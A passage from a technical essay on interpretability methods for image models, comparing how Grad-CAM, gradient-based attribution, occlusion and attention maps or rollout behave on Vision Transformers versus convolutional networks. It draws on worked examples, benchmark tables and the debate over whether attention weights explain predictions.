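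ResNet-50 has the same weakness to some extent, since a single position in its last layers is also enough to classify many images. The class token makes decisions harder to trace, but decisions based on an average over positions, as in ResNet-50, are also harder to trace than they appear.

### Weights that depend on the image

A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that attention weights depend on the image's content. A developer who has worked out what an early filter does can apply that knowledge to the next thousand X-rays, whereas an attention map shows how the model routed information for only one X-ray.

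This also complicates experiments that remove part of the input. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an experimenter deletes the first token, the other two rise to 73% and 27%, although nothing about them has changed. The effect on the answer then reflects both the loss of one token and the greater influence of the others. Blacking out a patch causes a similar shift. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out patches, the deeper layers of a Vision Transformer concentrated their attention on the patches that remained.

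Convolutional networks also respond differently to different images. They replace negative totals with zero, so which filters pass on a signal depends on the picture. But each filter combines the same neighbours in the same proportions for every image. A Vision Transformer uses the image to compute how strongly two distant places are connected.

### When half the picture is missing

Naseer and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet after setting randomly chosen patches of each picture to black. With half of the patches gone, DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer, got about 70% right, while ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters, got 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B got 37% right even with 90% of the patches missing. DeiT-B's class token also changed much less than ResNet-50's final features. With half of the patches gone, the correlation with the original was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13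 for ResNet-50.

Redundant evidence like this is a problem for any method that hides one region at a time. If either the ears or the muzzle is enough to identify a husky, hiding just one of them changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley values are one attempt to deal with this, by averaging a region's effect over many combinations of other regions.

But the gap between 70% and 0.1% exaggerates what attention contributes. DeiT models learn from heavily altered pictures, including ones with pasted rectangles, while this ResNet-50 did not. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compared DeiT with a ResNet of similar accuracy. When only a few patches, such as four, were corrupted, neither model did much worse, and DeiT's advantage appeared only as the number grew. Hiding one small region may therefore reveal little about either model.

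Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ViT-CX*, studied what redundancy does to heatmaps. Their method covers the picture with a series of masks, each of which keeps some pixels and hides others, and records the class score sᵢ that the model gives with mask i. A pixel's importance is the sum of the scores of the masks that keep it:

S(x) = Σᵢ sᵢMᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is 1 if mask i fully keeps pixel x and 0 if it hides it, with values in between allowed. Writing each score as the average μ plus a deviation βᵢ gives

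S(x) = Σᵢ βᵢMᵢ(x) + μ Σᵢ Mᵢ(x)

The second sum only measures how often the masks kept the pixel. If almost any part of the picture is enough for the right answer, μ is close to 1, the deviations are small and the second term dominates. The heatmap then shows which pixels the masks kept most often instead of which ones the model used. Dividing S(x) by Σᵢ Mᵢ(x) fixes this because it turns the second term into the constant μ.

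Xie and colleagues call such cases causal overdetermination. In ViT-B/16, the average score was above 0.9 for 20.95% of ImageNet's validation images. They give no matching figure for a convolutional network, so the result shows that the problem is common in Vision Transformers but not that it is worse in them.

They also found that masking an object can leave evidence of it in the image. When they blacked out a goldfish and kept the background, the model still gave "goldfish" a score of 0.973, apparently because the black area was shaped like a fish. The score fell to 0.005 after they added random noise to the hidden area.

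### What the models need for an answer

Jiang, Khorram and Li compared the two families directly in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022). They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 cells, blurred most of the cells and searched for the smallest sets of clear cells that gave at least 90% of the model's original confidence. They then removed cells from these sets one by one and counted how many of the smaller sets still gave at least half of the original confidence.

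| Model | Smallest sufficient sets per picture | Cells per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the ResNets as disjunctive. Any of several small combinations of cells is enough for a confident prediction, but removing one cell from a combination often destroys most of the confidence. Most transformers are more compositional. Many cells each contribute to the prediction, and losing one lowers the confidence only a little. A single heatmap can mislead in both cases. For a disjunctive model, it may show one sufficient combination and omit the others. For a compositional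 model, it may make evidence spread across many cells look concentrated in a few.

Convolutional and attention-based models appear on both sides of this division. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, behaves like a transformer here. DeiT-S behaves like a ResNet if it learns from a convolutional teacher. The biggest factor was normalisation, the step that rescales numbers between layers. Transformers normally rescale all the channels of a token together, while ResNets use batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately. Switching to batch normalisation cut the figure in the last column by 78% in both a ConvNeXt and a Swin model with reduced receptive fields. Jiang and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the answer.

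The size of the gap depends on how the experimenter hides the cells. With plain grey instead of blur, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ResNet-50's from 297 to 234, which reduced the ratio between them from about 24 to about six.

### The patch grid

If a chest X-ray is 35 cm wide and the hospital's software shrinks it to 224 pixels, each of ViT-B/16's patches covers 2.5 cm. A 1 cm nodule can fit inside a single patch, and an attention map can't show where in the patch it is. The nodule could also straddle four patches. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of vision-language models, notes that moving the grid by a few pixels changes which features the boundaries split, which can affect performance.

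ResNet-50's heatmaps are no finer, because they are usually drawn from its last feature map. That map has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 5 cm of the same X-ray, and its receptive field is wider still. But ResNet-50's earlier layers have much finer maps, which an analyst can use to find smaller details, while a standard Vision Transformer keeps the same 14 × 14 grid throughout. Smaller patches would make the grid finer but require much more computation, since halving their width multiplies the number of attention weights by about 16.

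### Differences of kind and of degree

Image-dependent connections are the only feature that all these attention models have and ordinary convolutional networks lack. Even Swin, which limits attention to windows and averages over positions, recalculates for each image how strongly one patch affects another. An analyst therefore has to trace these connections separately for each image.

The first layer's unlimited reach and the class token are also differences in kind, but they are features of the standard Vision Transformer that a designer can remove. The other differences are matters of degree. In both families, deep layers mix information from most of the picture and evidence can be redundant, and the patch grid is coarse mainly in comparison with a ResNet's early layers. For these differences, the training recipe or the type of normalisation can matter as much as the choice between convolution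 and attention. A company that replaced an old ResNet with a ConvNeXt would keep its convolutions, yet might need to recheck its explanation method as carefully as if it had switched to a Vision Transformer.

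## How heatmap methods built for convolutional networks perform on transformers

Many published heatmaps of Vision Transformers come from Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks in 2016. Grad-CAM splits a ResNet's class score exactly over the cells of the last feature map. It can't do this for a standard Vision Transformer, though its maps may highlight the object almost as well.

### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

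Zhou and colleagues' early heatmaps required a network that averages each of its final feature maps and passes the averages to a linear layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to other convolutional networks by using gradients instead of that layer's weights. A gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one number inside the network changes.

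Let s be the score of a class before softmax, fₖ(x, y) the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get a weight for it:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₓᵧ ∂s/∂fₖ(x, y)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y))

In a network with average pooling and a linear output layer, the score is

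s = b + (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Σₓᵧ fₖ(x, y)

where b is a constant. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, and averaging it changes nothing. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the heatmap at (x, y) equals (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), and these values add up to exactly s − b.

Suppose a network has a 2 × 2 grid and two feature maps, one that responds to fur and one that responds to water. The class "dog" has a weight of 3 for fur and −1 for water, the class "otter" has a weight of 1 for fur and 2 for water, and b is zero.

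| Position | Fur | Water | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "otter" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Whole picture | mean 2 | mean 2 | total 4 | total 6 |

The score for "dog" is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which equals the sum of its four contributions, and the same is true for "otter". The two maps differ, so the explanation is class-specific. When Grad-CAM replaces the −1 with zero, the map for "dog" totals 5 instead of 4, and a viewer can no longer see that the water counted against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those values probably belong to other classes, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating objects.

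The exact split depends on the network's final layers. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, examined networks whose last layer has a separate weight for every position. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a value of 2 in the top left and bottom right corners and zero elsewhere. If the weights are 3 in the top left, −1 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere, the score is 6 − 2 = 4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and colours both corners equally, although the bottom right lowered the score. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, which here is its weight, and gets 6 and −2. In their experiments, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger, smoother areas than HiResCAM, so a map may look more complete because it includes places that the model did not use.

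### Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer

ViT-B/16 computes its scores from the class token alone, so the gradients of the final patch tokens are all zero and a Grad-CAM map drawn from them is blank. An analyst has to use tokens from an earlier point, where the patches can still affect the class token. The last such point is the input to the attention step of layer 12. The *Introduction* in the documentation for pytorch-grad-cam, a popular software library, recommends using the rescaled tokens there.

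At that point, the score is no longer a weighted sum over image locations, so the values in the map don't add up to it. Softmax and a feed-forward block lie between the patches and the score, and part of the class token's content bypasses the attention step through the shortcut connection.

The gradients also differ from patch to patch. Within one head, a change in the value vector of a patch with an attention weight of 0.3 affects the class token 100 times as much as the same change in a patch with a weight of 0.003. Grad-CAM loses this difference by averaging the gradients across patches, so it can highlight a patch that contributed almost nothing to the class token. Draelos and Carin's objection therefore applies here too.

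The analyst could also choose a different layer or a different quantity within it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six quantities in each layer, including the attention weights and the output of the feed-forward block. For each one, the analyst can use either the class token's gradient or the average over the patches. With 12 layers, this gives well over 100 possible maps for one picture and one answer.

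Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. The middle layers often produced more convincing maps than the last one, as one would expect if location information fades near the end of the network. Including the class token when averaging the gradients matters less, and *LeGrad* (2024) reports that it improved results only slightly.

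Few papers justify how they adapt Grad-CAM to Vision Transformers. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to these models, mostly from computer vision conferences and the journal *IEEE Access*. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library. If a researcher tries several versions and publishes the most convincing map, the choice favours plausibility, and readers cannot tell that this happened.

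### Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion

Other methods score the pixels themselves and need no feature maps, so they run on a Vision Transformer without any adaptation.

The simplest heatmap method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The gradient shows which small pixel changes would affect the score, but these can differ from the pixels that produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a model is already certain of its answer, the gradient can be close to zero even for the pixels that led to that answer.

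Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the model's output, x the image and x′ the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the rest, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. This is a problem for X-rays, where air is black.

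Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". The method works on any image model, but it can miss redundant evidence.

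### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Most evidence about these methods comes from convolutional networks. To see whether it holds for transformers, Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks in a benchmark dated August 2026. They tested every network on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and explained the class it predicted for each one.

Six of the methods use pixel gradients. They include plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ use feature maps, while occlusion, RISE and LIME hide parts of the picture. Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, and AttnLRP passes the score backwards through the network. Both ran only on ViT-B/16.

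The networks included ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values before computing attention. MaxViT-S alternates between attention within small blocks and attention across a sparse grid that spans the image. MobileViT-v2 combines convolution with attention.

The benchmark used two measures of how well the heatmaps located objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random point hits about 60% of the time. The stricter pixel-mask score is the share of the map's total value that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map would score about 0.18.

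| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | Grad-CAM++, mask | VarGrad, mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
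| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The two scores can differ widely. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B because the highest point was always inside the box, but only 51% of the map's value lay on the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed the mask score for six of the methods, and none exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad's mask score matched or beat Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

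Grad-CAM's mask score was almost as high on ViT-B/16 (0.56) as on ResNet-50 (0.58), which is good evidence that the method still works on transformers. Pixel-gradient methods lost more. VarGrad's mask score fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and integrated gradients fell from 0.92 to 0.64 in the pointing game, barely better than chance. Occlusion fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the pointing game and attention rollout scored 0.64.

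On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored below chance in the pointing game, although the network has a 7 × 7 feature map like Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly that the final features vary little across the image. In 20 images, their variation relative to the mean was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for Swin-B. Integrated gradients still scored 0.90 on this network, so the problem affects only some methods.

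The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in architecture may not explain every gap in the benchmark. Small size alone does not explain the EfficientViT result, because Grad-CAM did worse on the version with 24 million parameters than on the one with 9 million. For ViT-B/16, the benchmark used only the Grad-CAM setup that pytorch-grad-cam recommends, and any of the other hundred or so maps might have scored higher or lower.

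A method's ranking on one network only weakly predicts its ranking on another. The average correlation between the networks' pointing-game rankings was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Part of this disagreement may come from the pointing game. Eight of the 11 methods scored 0.92 or more on ResNet-50, so tiny differences could change their order. The drop in Grad-CAM++'s performance is too large to explain this way.

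The methods differed much more in speed than in accuracy. Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per picture, integrated gradients half a second and occlusion 11 seconds. Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default for Vision Transformers without linear attention. That is reasonable for locating objects, where their evidence is strongest.

### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to correct Grad-CAM's tendency to fade out features that cover a small area. In their example, three feature maps respond to parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own coefficient, which can make the three weights equal.

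Heatmap methods seemed to work on convolutional networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps for 250 pictures and asked which best described the object. Out of 250 points, Grad-CAM++ received about 110 and Grad-CAM 56, with the rest going to "same". They took this as evidence of greater trust in the model, but the study measured how plausible the heatmaps looked to people.

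The coefficient for a position is a ratio of higher derivatives:

a = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σf)

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score's exponential with respect to the feature's value at that position, and Σf is the sum of the feature map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the network is linear around the current image. If g is the ordinary gradient, D₂ is then proportional to g² and D₃ to g³, so the ratio becomes

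a = 1 / (2 + g Σf)

In a typical convolutional network, f is never negative because the network replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM++ also ignores negative gradients, so the denominator is always at least 2. The values in a transformer's tokens can be negative. If g is 0.5 and Σf is −3.9, the denominator is 0.05 and the coefficient is 20. If Σf is −4.1 instead, the coefficient is −20. A change in the image too small to see could therefore turn a feature from strong evidence for a class into strong evidence against it.

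Swin-B also has negative values, yet Grad-CAM++ is stable on it, so negative values can't fully explain the instability. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention explains the difference. When every patch affects the class token through the same softmax, the second term of the denominator combines many positive and negative influences and can cancel the first. They expect fewer influences and less cancellation when attention is limited to windows, as in Swin-B.

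Their stability test fits this account. They altered each picture slightly and measured how much its heatmap changed, so lower scores mean more stable heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. In a second run on 100 pictures, the median on ViT-B/16 was only 2.0, but the worst score was 523, and 12 pictures produced no usable map. On MaxViT-S, which also has attention across the whole image, 78 of the 100 pictures produced no usable map. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable.

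This evidence is indirect because the networks differ in other ways. The maps for ViT-B/16 came from the input to the last layer, while those for the other networks came from the final output. The choice of layer and software affects stability, since plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 scored 1.94 in the main test and 0.27 in the second run. The main results also come from a single random seed, and a few extreme pictures can dominate an average. This may partly explain VarGrad's 73.5 on Swin-B.

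Stability doesn't guarantee a useful map either. Attention rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16 (0.09), but its maps were so flat that they barely located anything.

### Locating an object and explaining an answer

Both location scores rate a heatmap by how well it highlights the object, but the model may have used something else. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. Scoring that heatmap against a box around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, even if it helped the model recognise the insect.

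ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map splits the network's score exactly, apart from the negative values, yet 42% of the map's value lies outside the object. Some of this may come from the coarse 7 × 7 grid, whose cells extend beyond the object's edges, and some from background that the network used. The mask score can't separate the two, or show whether the value inside the outline is on the parts of the object that mattered.

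Nishankar and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness directly, using the standard test, faithfulness correlation. They altered 224 randomly chosen points in a picture, recorded how much the class score changed, and repeated this 20 times. They then checked whether the score changed more when the heatmap had given the altered points higher values. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

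With these settings, the test seems to have measured mostly noise, so its results do not mean that all the methods are equally faithful. The 224 points make up less than half a percent of the picture, so altering them may hardly affect the model. The scores for individual pictures varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about as much as correlations based on 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically would (about 0.23).

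In a second test, which removed points in steps of 448, Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to 0.013 on ViT-B/16, although it located objects about equally well on both. The differences between methods on this test narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055), so the result is only suggestive. But it is consistent with Grad-CAM still finding the object in a Vision Transformer without showing how much each patch contributed to the answer.

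## Attention maps: how they are computed and what they leave out

An attention map shows weights that a Vision Transformer already computes for every picture, so it takes almost no extra computation, whereas Grad-CAM estimates a patch's importance from gradients. The weights alone don't explain an answer, though people easily mistake the map for a record of what the model used. Two standard ways of drawing the map can also rank the same patches differently.

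### The last-layer map

In layer 12 of ViT-B/16, each of the 12 heads has a 197 × 197 table of attention weights. To draw the usual map, the analyst takes the class token's row from each table, averages the 12 rows and drops the class token's weight on itself. The other 196 weights form a 14 × 14 grid. Software stretches this grid over the picture and colours it so that the largest weight is the brightest.

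These maps became popular in 2021 with the original DINO model. Darcet and colleagues recount that its last layer often attended to whole objects, although the model was trained without labels. Swin has no class token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues instead averaged the attention that each token receives from all the others.

The colouring does not show absolute amounts of attention. If the class token gives 90% of its attention to itself and spreads 10% over the patches, the map can look the same as if the patches had received all of it.

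The map also leaves out the earlier layers. By layer 12, the tokens have already exchanged information 11 times, so a bright square may represent information from elsewhere in the picture.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. The better known is attention rollout. It treats each layer as a simple mixing step, in which a token keeps its old content and adds an attention-weighted average of all the tokens:

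new tokens = old tokens + A × old tokens = (A + I) × old tokens

A is the layer's table of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the shortcut connection. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Each row of Rₗ estimates the mix of original inputs in one token after layer l. Multiplying the matrices is a quick way to add up the weights of all the routes that information could take, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it. In ViT-B/16, about 10²⁵ routes lead from a given patch to the final class token, because the information can be in any of 197 tokens after each of the first 11 layers.

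A two-layer model with a class token and two patches, a and b, is small enough to work out by hand. In layer 1, b attends to a with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while a and the class token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the class token attends to a with weight 0.2 and to b with weight 0.8.

The last-layer map therefore assigns 0.2 to patch a and 0.8 to patch b. Rollout halves the layer 1 weights and adds 0.5 for the shortcut, so b becomes a mixture of 0.4 from a and 0.6 from b. In layer 2, the class token's mixture is 0.5 from itself, 0.1 from a and 0.4 from b. Patch a gets 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26, and patch b gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

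| Method | Class token | Patch a | Patch b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer map | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Rollout without the shortcut | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last-layer map makes b look four times as important as a. Rollout puts a slightly ahead, because b attended mostly to a in layer 1. Without the shortcut (bottom row), a gets more than five times as much weight as b.

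Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer language model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They blanked out the words one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the attention weights in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout.

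That is a large improvement, but it did not carry over to a pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients in that model, the correlations were 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that they compared rollout with no established method except raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

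Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input to the output. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it slow for images.

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes how researchers later extended both methods from text to vision. Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout on ViT-B/16 had weak location scores and produced flat maps, which gives little reason to prefer it for locating objects. The maps are probably flat partly because each multiplication averages the mixtures from the layer below, and an average tends to be flatter than the maps that go into it.

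### What the weights leave out

Suppose b's value vector in layer 2 is close to zero. The class token then receives almost nothing from b, so the 0.16 from a through b is mostly lost too. Almost everything the class token receives from the patches comes directly from a. But b still gets 0.8 on the last-layer map and 0.24 in rollout, because neither calculation includes the value vectors.

Even when no value vector is zero, different sets of weights can give the same output. A head in ViT-B/16 combines 197 value vectors into a single vector of 64 numbers. Even though the weights must sum to 1, there are at least 132 independent ways to change them slightly without changing the head's output. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to repair raw attention, some of which remove this freedom or account for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

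Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In the example, the last-layer map would still be brightest at b even if b lowered the score for "malignant" and a raised it.

An attention map is also the same for every class the model could predict. For Rudin's photograph of a husky, an attention map from ViT-B/16 would be identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", because the model computes all its class scores from the same final class token. Methods that add gradients to attention try to show whether each part of the image raises or lowers the score of a particular class.

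Averaging the heads loses more information. For example, one head might put 90% of its attention on a lesion and add a large vector to the class token, while the other 11 put 90% on a corner of the picture and add almost nothing. The average would then be at least 0.82 for the corner and less than 0.09 for the lesion. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity and note that rollout can also follow each head separately, though this ignores any information exchanged between heads.

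Neither map includes the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of ViT-B/16. A block could combine an edge from one patch with a texture from another into a new feature, with no obvious way to divide the credit between the two patches.

Rollout includes the shortcut connection but assumes it always counts for half. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the sizes of the vectors that the shortcut and the patches add to the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 models. Both contributed substantially in the three smaller models, but in the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, most of the result came through the shortcut. A fixed half would therefore overstate how much that layer's attention contributed.

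*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative pictures and measuring a token's influence by discarding it. This is sensible because an attention map can only suggest a spurious cue, such as a hospital's metal marker.

### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known dispute about attention concerns text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network, which processes one word after another. A single attention layer then weighted the resulting word vectors, and the model made its prediction from their weighted average. Researchers often highlighted the words with high weights, implying that these words were responsible for the prediction.

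Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were true, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement with gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

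Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be the reason for the prediction.

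The attention weights did better in some cases. On hospital discharge notes, shuffling them changed the output a lot when the model had detected diabetes, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the weights' agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 for film reviews and to between 0.5 and 0.85 for most other tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered agreement because it mixes information between words before attention weights them.

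In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement with other measures but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that apply to every text. Jain and Wallace had instead adjusted the weights freely for each text. For an average film review, they could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output. Alternatives are easy to find under those conditions, and finding them does not show that any real model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

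"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest fixes all the attention weights at the same value and retrains the model. On news articles, this reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The task hardly needs attention, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains a model's predictions. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. For some diabetes notes, they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace were less surprising.

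The other two tests go together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. Then they gave various sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately, to see which were useful:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes notes | F1, film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
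| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on both tasks, so they were not arbitrary. But this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode how important words are independently of the model. Such weights could be a good guide to which words matter for diagnosing diabetes but a poor guide to which words this model used.

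They also found that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. They concede that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an explanation has to be unique. A developer looking for a shortcut in the model would probably say it has to be, because a map that highlights one of several possible explanations can leave out the shortcut.

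### What carries over to images

The correlations from 2019 are weak evidence about Vision Transformers, which have many attention layers and no recurrent network. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, so their results may not extend to other models. Jain and Wallace's diagnosis applies better to them. If mixing information before the attention step makes the weights misleading, the last layer of a Vision Transformer should have the same problem, because 11 layers of attention have already mixed the patches.

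The argument from alternative weights also applies to Vision Transformers, as does the reply to it. Because of the 132 spare directions, other weights would give exactly the same output from a head in ViT-B/16, but a trained model might never compute them. Alternatives are more likely when a picture contains redundant evidence, because a model could attend to different parts of it and give the same answer.

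Attention can be almost the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model that was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, while "do not" received 0.6% in both. By analogy, an attention map centred on a tumour might not help a radiologist tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

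*Order in the Court* mentions another objection, that there is little reason to argue about attention when other measures of importance exist. This objection is weaker for Vision Transformers because those measures have their own problems there. For example, integrated gradients did no better than rollout in the pointing game on ViT-B/16.

### Bright spots on empty background

Many attention maps are brightest on patches of sky or plain wall. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues traced these spots to outlier tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, the outliers appeared from about layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes examined, only the three largest had them.

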